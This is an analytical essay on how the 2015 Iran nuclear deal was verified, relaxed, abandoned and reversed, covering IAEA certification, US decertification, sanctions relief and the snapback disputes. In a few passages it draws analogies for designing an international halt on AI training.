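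On 14 January 2016 the Joint Commission (2016) decided that Iran must move all its heavy water above 130 tonnes abroad before Implementation Day, where it would stay under IAEA verification until sold. This cleared the way for the certificate two days later. Albright and Stricker called it a loophole because Iran still owned the heavy water in Oman. They also reported that the Arak plant was producing more than 25 tonnes a year, rather than the expected 16. They complained that the US Department of Energy's purchase of 32 tonnes disrupted a young North American supply industry.

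Iran still went over the 130-tonne line twice in 2016. The IAEA measured 130.9 tonnes of heavy water in February and 130.1 tonnes in November. Iran shipped the surplus abroad each time, and no participant used the deal's formal complaint procedure. The larger excess was only 0.7 per cent, and it posed no immediate danger because Iran had no finished reactor to use it in. A government that invoked the heaviest penalties over it would have looked absurd. Critics nevertheless worried that Iran was learning how much it could get away with. Hibbs and Persbo had warned a year earlier that such small tests could grow if the other participants let them pass.

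### The closing of the past-weapons-work file

The IAEA had been investigating since 2003 whether Iran had worked on a bomb, a question it called the "possible military dimensions" of the programme. Iran denied it, stopped cooperating late in 2014 and resumed the following year. On the day the deal was concluded, Iran and the agency signed a separate "roadmap" for settling the matter. Iran had to complete its part by 15 October 2015, and Amano had to deliver a final assessment by 15 December.

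The deal also committed the six powers to submit a resolution to the IAEA's board "with a view to closing the issue", though it preserved the board's right to decide. They made this promise in July, before Amano's inspectors had done the work the board was supposed to rely on. Iran had to complete the activities in the roadmap, such as answering questions and attending meetings, but the deal did not require its answers to be true or the agency to accept them. The issue was not among the eleven steps that triggered sanctions relief. The Additional Protocol's stronger inspection rights did not help either, because Iran would apply the protocol only from Implementation Day.

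Hibbs and Persbo foresaw that the agency would lose credibility if it declared the matter resolved without convincing evidence, but that Iran might walk away if the agency reported frankly. In a frank report on 2 December 2015, Amano concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued later. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and the agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009. At Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected explosives tests, Iran's years of rebuilding had seriously hampered verification, and the agency didn't accept Iran's explanation of what the building there had been for.

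On 15 December the board closed its consideration of the matter by consensus. Iran did not have to admit anything and never did. The agency had contradicted Iran's official account, but governments decided that this need not hold up the deal.

Critics such as Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's inspections, argued that without a full account of past work as a baseline, inspectors could not know which people, documents and equipment to track, or how quickly Iran could build a weapon once it had the uranium. Kerry had said in June 2015 that Washington already knew what Iran had done and cared more about what it would do next. If the Americans had insisted on a confession, there might well have been no deal, and so no inspectors counting centrifuges at Natanz.

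Later events supported the critics on the narrower point. In 2018 Israel displayed a secret archive on the weapons project that its agents had taken from Tehran. From 2019 the IAEA reported uranium particles at undeclared sites in Iran, and Iran's failure to explain them led the board to find against it in June 2025. Hibbs and Persbo had advised the board to put on record that closing the file would not limit the agency's right to pursue such questions. The IAEA pursued them under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, which the closure had left intact, but some of the evidence was by then more than fifteen years old.

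### The Broader Conclusion

The Broader Conclusion was the second certificate in the deal, and it requires far more of inspectors than the first. The IAEA must find that a state has accounted for all its declared nuclear material and that it has no undeclared material or activities. Inspectors cannot establish the second point by counting. Under the Additional Protocol, the state declares much more about its mines, research and manufacturing, and inspectors can visit sites at 24 hours' notice, or two hours in some cases. They take surface samples to look for uranium particles. Analysts compare the declarations with these results, satellite images and trade records, and ask the state to explain whatever doesn't fit. At some point the agency judges that the evidence is complete enough, and it reviews that judgement every year.

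In August 2015, Hibbs and Persbo counted 65 states that had received the conclusion, out of 126 with an Additional Protocol in force. They stress that a state without it has not necessarily broken any rule. The time it takes varies widely. Japan's protocol came into force in December 1999, and the agency reached the conclusion in 2004. Turkey waited from 2001 until 2012. Neither had a record like Iran's, which Hibbs and Persbo describe as nearly two decades of violations.

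Iran applied the protocol from January 2016 until February 2021, when it stopped in response to continuing US sanctions. The agency never reached the Broader Conclusion for Iran. Five years would have been a short time to reach it even for a cooperative state with a clean past, and the uranium particles raised new questions from 2019 onwards.

Iran had a reason to seek the conclusion under the deal, because reaching it would have brought forward the second round of sanctions relief. That relief was due in October 2023 anyway, so the IAEA could speed it up by reaching the conclusion but could not delay it by declining to.

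### Limits that ended by date

The Broader Conclusion had no effect on the limits. The 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment was due to end in 2031, whether the IAEA had reached the conclusion in 2020 or still had doubts in 2031. Unless the text provided otherwise, each limit's period was counted from Implementation Day, which gives the dates below. Several of the limits did not last until those dates, because Iran began breaching the deal in 2019.

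| Limit or monitoring measure | Length | Due to end or loosen |
|---|---|---|
| No new advanced centrifuges for stock; after this, up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 machines a year, at first without rotors | 8 years | January 2024 |
| Tests of IR-6 and IR-8 machines only in smaller groups; after this, up to 30 machines of each | 8.5 years | July 2024 |
| At most 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
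| Enrichment research with four newer centrifuge models only; no prototype of another model without the commission's approval | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to at most 3.67 per cent, and only at Natanz; at most 300 kg of enriched uranium; no uranium at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No reprocessing of spent fuel, no uranium metal, no new heavy-water reactors | 15 years | January 2031 |
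| Daily access to Natanz on request; the 24-day procedure for disputed sites | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Shipping spent fuel from the rebuilt Arak reactor abroad | Lifetime of the reactor | No date |

Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement and its pledge never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date. The Additional Protocol could have become permanent only if Iran's parliament ratified it. The deal obliged Iran to seek ratification on Transition Day, but nobody could compel the parliament to vote for it. Iranian sources told Hibbs and Persbo that their negotiators had resisted a firmer promise because they wanted to keep leverage over American lawmakers, who might refuse to lift the remaining sanctions.

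The participants could defend the dates on several grounds. Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and no general rule caps the level. Iran accepted the limits as voluntary and temporary, and the deal's preamble promised that its programme would eventually be treated like that of any other such state. If the limits had lasted until other governments were satisfied, Washington could have prolonged them indefinitely by never declaring itself satisfied. Iran had reason to fear this, since Congress's test for ending sanctions demanded changes far outside the nuclear programme. Fixed dates also protected the IAEA, because no government could extend the limits by pressing inspectors to find fault.

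In the deal's preface, the Western participants said they expected that carrying it out would "progressively" give them confidence that Iran's programme was peaceful. Fifteen years of inspection would also give the agency a far better picture of the programme than it had in 2015.

However, a fixed end date applies regardless of behaviour, and critics such as Chin and Lincy objected that Iran could enrich to weapons grade once the fifteen years were up. The participants' main threat was that any of them could bring back UN sanctions. That power was also due to end with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, more than five years before the enrichment cap.

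The negotiators could have combined the two approaches by ending the limits after fifteen years or on the Broader Conclusion, whichever came later. The conclusion would then have been a real condition, but an agency whose board includes Iran's rivals could have kept the limits in place indefinitely by withholding it. Anyone drafting an AI halt faces the same choice. A fixed end date would release developers even if nobody had learned how to make the systems safe, while an open-ended condition would require each government to trust whoever applies it.

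A fixed date also did not ensure that Iran would wait for it. In January 2021, five years into the fifteen-year ban, Iran announced that it was preparing to produce uranium metal, which can form the core of a bomb. The E3 (2021) replied that Iran had no credible civilian use for the metal and urged it to stop.

### Transition Day, 18 October 2023

When the first big date arrived, the United States had left the deal and Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The text still required the EU to end its remaining proliferation sanctions that day, the United States to ask Congress for the promised repeal, and Iran to seek ratification of the Additional Protocol.

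UN restrictions on Iran's missile trade lapsed that day without another vote, because the Security Council had written their expiry into the 2015 resolution. Russia announced that countries no longer needed the Council's approval to trade missile technology with Iran. European sanctions stayed in place. In September the E3 had said they would keep their nuclear, arms and missile measures because Iran had been in breach since 2019, and the EU's governments made the same choice in October. Britain, which had left the EU, kept its measures under its own law. All of them said they would lift the sanctions if Iran returned to full compliance.

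Iran called the European decision to withhold the Transition Day relief unlawful. On the wording alone, Iran had an argument, since the relevant clause mentions a date and the IAEA's conclusion but does not make relief depend on Iran's conduct. Hibbs and Persbo had nonetheless assumed in 2015 that the relief would come on schedule only if Iran was implementing the agreement. The Europeans relied on the deal's dispute procedure, which they had started in January 2020 without resolving the dispute. It allows a participant whose complaint remains unresolved to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Iran had used the same words to justify exceeding the deal's limits after the American withdrawal.

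The IAEA had no formal part in this dispute. The Europeans cited figures on Iran's enrichment from its quarterly reports, but the deal did not make the agency responsible for deciding whether Iran had earned the second round of relief. The American commitment was no longer of any use to Iran, because the administration was not in the deal and did not ask Congress to repeal the sanctions. Iran did not ratify the Additional Protocol, which it had stopped applying more than two years earlier.

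## Why did a clean inspection record not keep the relief in place?

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. In his speech that day he objected to what the deal allowed Iran to do and to what it left out, but he did not accuse the inspectors of miscounting. No inspection result could have met his objections. American law let him act on them by refusing to sign a political certificate that was separate from the inspections, or by letting sanctions waivers expire, which they did unless his officials renewed them.

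### What the inspectors were reporting

The IAEA issued its last quarterly report before the US withdrawal on 22 February 2018. Under the Joint Commission's counting rules, Iran held 109.5 kg of low-enriched uranium, just over half of the 202.8 kg it was allowed. It had 117.9 tonnes of heavy water against a ceiling of 130. It had not enriched uranium above the 3.67 per cent limit, and Fordow held 1,020 centrifuges in six cascades and no nuclear material. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the agency had verified Iran's compliance in nine consecutive reports by the end of 2017.

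On 5 March Amano told the agency's board that Iran "is implementing its nuclear-related commitments" (IAEA, 2018). He told reporters the same day that his inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran and had placed some 2,000 seals on material and equipment. Since Implementation Day, he said, they had made more than 60 visits under the Additional Protocol, entered more than 190 buildings and reached every location they needed to see.

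Two questions remained open, though neither amounted to a breach. The agency was still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear material, and would continue to do so until it reached the Broader Conclusion. In January, Iran had also written that it intended to build nuclear propulsion for ships, but it had not answered the agency's request for details. Amano warned that the deal's failure would be a great loss for verification, but said it was not the agency's role to comment on the parties' positions.

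### A second certificate, issued in Washington

The law that gave Congress time to review the deal, the U.S. Congress's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* (2015), also set the president a recurring task. At least every 90 days, he had to determine whether he could certify four things:

- Iran was "transparently, verifiably, and fully implementing" the agreement.
- Iran had committed no material breach, or had cured any that it committed.
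- Iran had taken no action, covert or open, that could significantly advance a nuclear weapons programme.
- Suspending the sanctions was proportionate to the steps Iran had taken to end its illicit nuclear programme, and vital to American national security.

The IAEA's reports gave direct evidence of whether Iran was implementing or breaching the deal, and some evidence about covert work. They could not settle whether relief was proportionate or vital to the United States. The other participants had never agreed to make relief depend on those two questions, and they had no say in how a US president answered them.

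If the president did not certify, even if he just stayed silent, the party leaders in each house had 60 days to introduce a bill restoring the sanctions. The Act prescribed the bill's title and wording, with a blank for the names of the laws, and limited House debate to two hours.

The Trump administration certified at first. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Certifies Iran's Compliance with Nuclear Deal* (2017) describes the April letter to Congress in which the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, confirmed that the Act's conditions were met but also announced a review of the relief. On 13 October 2017 Trump said that he "cannot and will not" certify again, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Iran Strategy*. He based the refusal on proportionality but also accused Iran of several violations.

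Tillerson had recently said that Iran was in technical compliance. When an interviewer asked him which was true, he answered "really both" and mentioned excess heavy water, according to *Trump Speech on Iran*, published by the United States Institute of Peace. The overruns of 2016 had been under one per cent, and Iran had corrected them. Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, told a House committee that month that he believed Iran was "fundamentally" complying, according to *Assessing The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Iran Deal*, a defence of the agreement by Cortright, a scholar of sanctions and peace.

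The refusal did not breach the deal (Arms Control Association, *Trump's "Decertification" Decision Sets Washington Up to Violate the Nuclear Deal*) or immediately bring back any sanctions (Jones Day, *Trump Announces New Iran Strategy, Decertifies Iran's Compliance with Iran Nuclear Deal*, 2017). Trump had wanted Congress to write new "trigger points" into American law, which would replace the deal's expiry dates and restrict missile tests (The Times of Israel, *Tillerson*, 2017). Congress let the 60 days pass without restoring the sanctions or adopting the new terms. In January 2018 Trump gave lawmakers and European allies 120 days to "fix" the agreement (Business Recorder, *Iran accord failure would be 'great loss'*, 2018).

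### Relief that ran out unless someone signed

Trump did not need Congress to end the relief, because it rested on temporary waivers. The administration had extended some of these on 14 September 2017, the day of the deadline, while it was still reviewing its Iran policy, according to the State Department's *Department Press Briefing with Spokesperson Heather Nauert* (2017). If nobody had signed the extensions, the waived sanctions would have applied again without a vote, a finding against Iran or notice to the other participants.

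Trump last renewed the waivers on 12 January 2018, which made 12 May, 120 days later, the next deadline. He announced the withdrawal on 8 May. He also signed a memorandum to begin reinstating the sanctions, because Obama had revoked executive orders and taken names off the blacklists, and undoing those steps required new action.

Relief therefore lasted only as long as each administration kept renewing it, two or three times a year. An AI halt could use the same default for the opposite purpose, to protect its limits. If permission to train above a compute cap lapsed unless governments renewed it, the cap would return when they did nothing.

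Iran protested through the channels it had. *Fifth six-month report of the Facilitator* (van Oosterom, 2018), a diplomat's account of how the Security Council was applying Resolution 2231, records that Iran's foreign minister, Zarif, wrote to the UN on 10 May that the US withdrawal was a "material breach" of the resolution. But on this point the resolution only called on states to take "such actions as may be appropriate" to support the deal, and the United States could veto any further resolution against itself. The Joint Commission could hear Iran's complaint, but it could not force a government that had left the deal to comply.

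### The American case for leaving

Trump (2018), in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, objected most strongly to the expiry dates. He said that "even if Iran fully complies" it could come to the verge of a bomb in a short time. This was a fair reading of the deal, which let the enrichment cap end in 2031 even if Iran complied perfectly. But leaving the deal gave up the nearly thirteen years that remained on the cap, in the hope that heavier sanctions would bring Iran back to sign what Trump called "a new and lasting deal". Iran exceeded the cap of 3.67 per cent in July 2019 and signed no such deal before the bombing of June 2025.

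Trump also complained that the deal did nothing about ballistic missiles or Iran's support for armed groups such as Hizballah. But the United States had kept its separate sanctions over both, so it could punish Iran for them while staying in the deal. His point about money is harder to answer. He said Iran's military budget had grown by almost 40 per cent since the agreement, and a government that earns more from oil can spend more on missiles even if it keeps to the nuclear limits.

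Trump said that the agency lacked an "unqualified right" to visit many important locations, including military ones. The deal's text supports him, since inspectors had to give reasons for a visit and a dispute could take 24 days. Amano replied that inspectors had reached every place they needed to visit, but inspectors ask only for places they have reason to suspect. Inspectors later found uranium particles at undeclared sites, which gives Trump's complaint more weight than it had in 2018, although they found the particles by gaining access and taking samples.

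Trump cited the weapons archive that Israel had displayed a week earlier as "definitive proof" that Iran had lied when it said its nuclear aims were peaceful. Amano's report of December 2015 had already contradicted that claim. The archive added detail and further damaged Iran's credibility, but Trump did not claim that it showed a breach of the 2015 limits.

Trump's own State Department had reported in April 2018 that Iran was fully implementing the deal and had committed no material breach, according to Cortright. Trump's supporters saw no contradiction between that finding and withdrawal. The Republican leaders of both houses, Paul Ryan and Mitch McConnell, called the deal "deeply flawed" in statements the White House collected, and Iran's compliance did not change the deal's terms. Britain, France and Germany thought that compliance was worth keeping. The two sides disagreed about the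 value of the limits, which the IAEA had no mandate to judge.

### Relief had disappointed Iran before 2018

Iranian officials had complained since the first months that the relief brought Iran little benefit in practice. In February 2018, three months before the withdrawal, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, warned that Iran could not stay in a deal with "no benefit for us" if banks and companies kept away, according to the news report *UN Atomic Agency*.

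The complaint had substance. Batmanghelidj, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *Using 'technical guarantees' to restore and sustain the Iran nuclear deal*, trace what happened to Iran's plan to replace its ageing airliners, the most visible business to follow the lifting of sanctions. Boeing signed its contract only in December 2016 and never delivered an aircraft. Airbus and the smaller European manufacturer ATR delivered 16 of the 120 aircraft Iran had ordered from them. Both companies needed special licences from the US Treasury because their planes contained American parts, and the large banks would not finance the purchases.

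Banks were the recurring obstacle. The Obama administration failed to persuade major banks to handle trade with Iran. State export-credit agencies in France, Germany, Italy and Denmark prepared schemes to finance it, but banks would not join even before Trump withdrew from the deal. Lifting the legal ban did not oblige banks to lend, and they had to consider the remaining American sanctions, the cost of checking Iranian customers and the chance that the ban would return before a loan was repaid.

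Batmanghelidj and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry in the deal. The IAEA verified Iran's commitments item by item, but nobody verified whether the other side's commitments had any effect. Western governments had lifted the restrictions and left the rest to the market. Iran was also partly to blame. According to the same paper, it still had to implement an international action plan against money laundering and terrorist finance, cut red tape and lower the reputational risk for investors.

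Iran did gain from sanctions relief after it began in 2016. Its oil exports roughly doubled, to more than two million barrels a day, because selling crude to existing customers required less long-term confidence than making a twenty-year investment. As a result, Washington could quickly take away the benefit Iran actually received.

### The sanctions return

The United States reimposed some sanctions in August 2018 and the rest, including those on oil and banking, in November. The French company Total, which had signed a 20-year contract in 2017 to develop an Iranian gas field, withdrew in August 2018 because it could not obtain an American exemption. SWIFT cut off some Iranian banks in November. Washington let eight buyers keep importing limited amounts of Iranian oil, then ended those exceptions in May 2019. Exports fell from around 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to less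 than half a million by mid-2019, on most estimates. Nobody has exact figures because Iranian tankers concealed their movements.

None of this required the agreement of the European Union, which kept its own relief in place and reactivated a blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. The statute did not work. Batmanghelidj and colleagues report that companies and banks still refused Iranian business, even in humanitarian goods that the sanctions did not cover, and gave commercial reasons. A European court could hardly force a bank to take an Iranian customer it did not want, and losing access to the American financial system would have cost the bank far more than a European fine. Chinese state companies were cautious too. In January 2019 Bank of Kunlun, which belongs to China's state oil company, changed its policies to comply with the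 American measures.

In the same month Britain, France and Germany founded INSTEX, a company in Paris meant to let trade continue without banks moving money between Europe and Iran. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and a French firm bought Iranian pistachios, the French firm would pay the German firm through INSTEX, and a partner company in Tehran would have the Iranian medicine buyer pay the Iranian pistachio seller.

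The scheme works only if trade in the two directions roughly balances. Iran's main export was oil, which INSTEX did not handle, so Iran had little else to sell to offset its purchases. The founders also limited INSTEX at first to food, medicine and medical devices, which American sanctions already exempted in principle. INSTEX completed its only transaction, a delivery of medical goods, in March 2020, and its shareholders closed it in 2023.

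### Iran's steps away from the limits

Iran did not respond to the US withdrawal immediately. According to Cortright, the next IAEA report listed 123.9 kg of low-enriched uranium and 120.3 tonnes of heavy water. In February 2019, nine months after the withdrawal, the IAEA (2019) measured 124.8 tonnes of heavy water, still under the deal's ceiling. Iran announced its first departure from the deal on 8 May 2019, a year after Trump's speech and six days after the oil exceptions ended. It proceeded in stages about 60 days apart and said it would reverse each one if the sanctions relief returned.

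| Date | What Iran did | What the deal had required |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stopped observing the caps on stocks | At most 300 kg of enriched uranium; 130 tonnes of heavy water |
| July 2019 | Passed 300 kg and began enriching to about 4.5 per cent | At most 3.67 per cent until 2031 |
| September 2019 | Dropped the limits on centrifuge research | Only small tests of newer models |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | No uranium there until 2031 |
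| January 2020 | Declared that no operational limit bound its enrichment | 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz |
| January 2021 | Began enriching to 20 per cent | At most 3.67 per cent |
| February 2021 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring | Both, for periods of up to 25 years |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 per cent | At most 3.67 per cent |

The pace of the steps in 2019 supports Iran's claim that it was applying pressure to recover the relief. The enrichment level rose by less than one percentage point that year, and inspectors stayed and reported every change. In March 2020 the IAEA (2020) still confirmed that Iran had not gone back to the Arak reactor's old design.

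Iran's steps in 2021 had other causes as well. Its parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent in December 2020, days after the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, for which Iran blamed Israel. By 16 February Iran had 17.6 kg of uranium enriched to that level, according to an AP report carried by Israel National News. The move to 60 per cent followed an attack on the power supply at Natanz on 11 April 2021. *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (Byrne Nason, 2021) describes a letter in which Iran's foreign minister called the attack "reckless sabotage". By then a new American president wanted to return to the deal, and talks had begun in Vienna that month. Uranium at 60 per cent gave Iran more to bargain with, but it had little civilian use and brought Iran much closer to a bomb.

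Verification weakened along with the limits. In a letter of 15 February 2021, reproduced by the IAEA (2021), Iran listed the monitoring of uranium ore concentrate and the use of modern surveillance technology among the measures it would stop. Byrne Nason describes a stopgap in which the agency's equipment kept recording for three months, later extended by one, and Iran stored the data so that inspectors could reconstruct the record later. In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment. The IAEA (2024) concluded that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuges and their key parts, heavy water and ore concentrate, meaning that it no longer had an unbroken record of them.

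### The argument over guarantees

When the Vienna talks opened, Iran wanted protection against a second withdrawal. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said in February 2021 that sanctions relief must happen "in practice", not just "on paper", and that Iran would verify it before returning to its limits. Ebrahim Raisi's government, which took office that August, asked for "objective guarantees".

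President Joe Biden's officials answered that no American president can bind the next. Biden could promise to keep the deal only while he held office. He did so in October 2021, in a joint statement with the leaders of Germany, France and Britain, on condition that Iran kept it too. A treaty would have needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which the deal's supporters never had. Even a treaty would not have been a full guarantee. Batmanghelidj and colleagues cite Trump's exit from the Paris climate agreement, but that is a weak example because the Senate never voted on Paris. George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 is a stronger one, because the Senate had approved that treaty.

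International courts did not protect the relief either. In 2018 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty between the two countries. The court provisionally ordered the United States to lift sanctions on medicine, food and farm equipment. The Trump administration rejected the order on national security grounds, and the court had no means of enforcing it.

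Batmanghelidj and colleagues proposed "technical guarantees", joint projects that make a political promise costly to abandon. They wrote for the European Leadership Network, a group of former and serving European officials, and the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation, which promotes trade with Iran. A suitable project would give the promise physical form, require both sides to invest, offer both of them benefits that depended on continued cooperation, and cause some unrecoverable losses if cooperation stopped. Their examples included a European trade bank for Iran with American licences, a financed programme to renew the airline fleet, loans to expand the port of Chabahar and a nuclear-fuel centre shared with Iran's Arab neighbours.

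They took the rebuilding of the Arak reactor as a precedent. The Trump administration did not fully revoke the waivers that let other participants work on civil nuclear projects, including Arak, until May 2020, two years after leaving the deal. This suggests that a shared project can delay a withdrawal without preventing it.

The aircraft contracts are a harder test. Boeing stood to lose $20 billion in business, according to press reports in 2018, and this did not stop Trump from leaving the deal. Batmanghelidj and colleagues could reply that Boeing had delivered nothing, so no factory or airline yet depended on continued trade. A working fleet that needed American parts every month might have created a stronger lobby. It might also have given Washington another way to put pressure on Iran, which would then have depended on those parts more than Boeing depended on Iran. The proposed trade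 bank had a similar weakness, because it would have needed broad licences from the same government that Iran wanted protection from.

Iran already had one physical guarantee, because if the relief ended it could rebuild its programme with the surplus centrifuges it had kept in storage. That prospect did not deter Trump, who had expected Iran to come back and negotiate.

The talks continued until late summer 2022 but failed to restore the deal. Guarantees were one obstacle among several. Iran also wanted the IAEA's inquiry into the uranium particles ended, but Western governments replied that only the agency could close it, once Iran had explained where the particles came from.

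## Who could reverse the relief, and why is the reversal still disputed?

Iran never obtained a guarantee against a second American withdrawal. The other powers, however, had been able to respond to an Iranian violation since 2015, when Resolution 2231 gave each of them the power to bring back the old UN sanctions if it believed Iran was in serious breach. The others could not veto the sanctions' return. The United States tried to use this power in 2020, and almost every other member of the Security Council ignored it. Britain, France and Germany tried in 2025. In late 2026 the Council's members still disagreed about whether any UN sanctions on Iran were in force.

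### How snapback works

Under paragraph 11 of the UN Security Council's resolution, a participant state can notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal. The EU is a participant but not a state, so it cannot do this. The Council must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted a draft after ten days, the Council's president must submit one. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, paragraph 12 puts six earlier resolutions back into force from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

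New UN sanctions normally need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). Under snapback, the governments that want to keep the relief must meet those requirements instead, so a permanent member that complains about Iran can block them with its own veto. Germany has no veto, so it would have needed a permanent member to cast one, or seven of the fifteen members to withhold their votes.

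Paragraph 13 provides one other way to stop the countdown. Only the state that complained can use it, by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved. The Council also promised to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board set up under the deal.

None of these paragraphs requires a finding by the IAEA. Although the relief had begun on the agency's report, one state could end it on the belief that Iran had broken the deal. The negotiators had good reason not to require a finding, because a country could then have kept the sanctions from returning by shutting inspectors out. Requiring one would also have given every interested government a motive to pressure the agency. But the rule gave Iran no protection against a complaint made in bad faith. Iran could respond only by abandoning its own commitments, and paragraph 13 recorded its statement that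 it would treat a return of the sanctions as grounds for doing so.

An AI halt could use the same mechanism. If governments had raised a compute cap after a favourable report, one state's complaint could restore the old cap, which would be an easy safeguard if the report was wrong. The mechanism would also let a country that was behind in AI stop its rivals' training whenever it liked.

Paragraph 14 gave companies little protection. Returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed, provided that carrying them out was consistent with both the deal and the old resolutions. A firm that had agreed to sell Iran something those resolutions banned could hardly rely on this.

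### The American attempt in 2020

In the summer of 2020 the Trump administration wanted to extend the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to expire that October. The UN Security Council voted on an American draft resolution to do so on 14 August. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, while Russia and China voted against and the other eleven members abstained. Six days later Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of its commitments under the nuclear deal.

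Iran was openly exceeding the deal's limits by then, so the argument was about whether the United States could still complain more than two years after leaving. The American case relied on the wording of paragraph 10 of the resolution, which names the United States as one of the "JCPOA participants." The Council had never amended that list, and the resolution contains no rule that removes a state for leaving the deal.

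Britain, France and Germany answered that the United States had ceased to be a participant on 8 May 2018. Trump's memorandum of that day was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". Iran cited a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice, under which a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that came with them. Even John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time of the withdrawal, agreed that the United States could not leave the deal and still use the parts it liked.

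The American reading fits the wording of paragraph 10 better, but its opponents better explained the purpose of snapback. The procedure existed to protect governments that were giving Iran relief, and the United States had stopped giving any. The negotiators could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence on what a state loses when it leaves the deal.

Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the American move. Indonesia, which held the presidency in August, said it was in no position to take further action, and no member put a draft to the vote. The United States held that the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to prevent it, and Pompeo declared on 19 September that they were back. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, replied that he would not act while it was uncertain whether the process had ever begun. Russia and China treated the arms embargo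 as having expired on schedule in October. The Biden administration withdrew the notification in February 2021.

No one with authority over both sides had ruled on the legal question. The American claim failed because other governments and UN staff did not act on it.

### The European notification of 2025

Britain, France and Germany had until 18 October 2025 to start snapback, because that power would expire with the resolution. Russia would also take over the Council's presidency on 1 October. The three countries notified the Council on 28 August, as Dawn (2025) reported, so the 30 days would end in late September.

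They had offered to extend the resolution if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its stock of enriched uranium, and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could restart, including at the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June.

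On 19 September the Council voted on the draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member could veto it.

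A week later Russia and China proposed a different draft, which would have extended the resolution to 18 April 2026 to give diplomacy more time. The vote was again four in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. In the debate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Russia argued that Iran had made serious progress on the European conditions and pointed to the Cairo agreement. France replied that Iran had still not restored cooperation or accounted for about 450 kg of enriched uranium, and had offered only "intermediate options" on talks with the United States. Slovenia and Sierra Leone wanted an extension to require specific steps from Iran.

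The IAEA negotiated the Cairo agreement, but Britain, France and Germany decided whether it was good enough. The agency could not measure whether Iran met one of their conditions, which concerned talks with the United States, a country that had bombed Iran three months earlier. The three governments still relied heavily on the agency's evidence, and Britain later cited more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation over six years. Those reports supported the complaint, but it did not legally require them.

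The 30 days ran out at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, when it was still evening in New York, so some accounts date the return of the sanctions to the 27th and others to the 28th. On the Western reading, states again had to embargo arms sales to Iran, stop trade in missile technology and freeze listed assets. The old resolutions also required Iran to suspend all enrichment, which the deal had allowed up to 3.67 per cent. The Council had never prohibited the purchase of Iranian oil, and American secondary sanctions had already driven most buyers away. The practical effect of the UN measures therefore depended largely on Russia and China, the likeliest sellers of arms to Iran, and both said that the sanctions had not returned.

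### Had the three governments lost the right?

Iran, Russia and China made several arguments, and they are not equally good.

One argument against snapback was that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. They had failed to give Iran the trade it was promised after the American withdrawal, and in 2023 they had kept sanctions they were due to lift. Russia's delegate called them "chronic violators" and later said they had lost the right to invoke snapback through such violations. Araghchi had written to the UN in July 2025 that they had lost their status as participants by supporting the June strikes. China put most of the blame on the United States, saying that American "maximum pressure" sanctions had left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance.

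This resembles the argument the Europeans made in 2020, that a state cannot enforce a deal it has abandoned. But Britain, France and Germany never announced that they were leaving. They stayed in the Joint Commission and kept most of their sanctions relief in place until 2025, though banks and companies made little use of it. Paragraph 11 also does not require the complaining state to have kept its own commitments. If it did, any participant could block the procedure by accusing the complaining state of a violation.

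The procedural objection is stronger. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, a complaining participant had to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process before it went to the Council. The Europeans had started that process in January 2020 and never finished it. They could answer that five years of failed talks were enough effort. Britain told the Council that the resolution requires only that a participant notify it of what the participant believes to be significant non-performance. The resolution's wording supports Britain. In paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, whereas in paragraph 11 it "decides" what follows from a notification, and its decisions bind member states.

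Iran also denied breaching the deal when its delegate addressed the Council on 19 September. It held that it had lawfully reduced its commitments in response to American sanctions and European inaction. However, a state may start snapback if it believes there has been a breach, so this defence could persuade Council members to vote for continued relief but could not invalidate the complaint.

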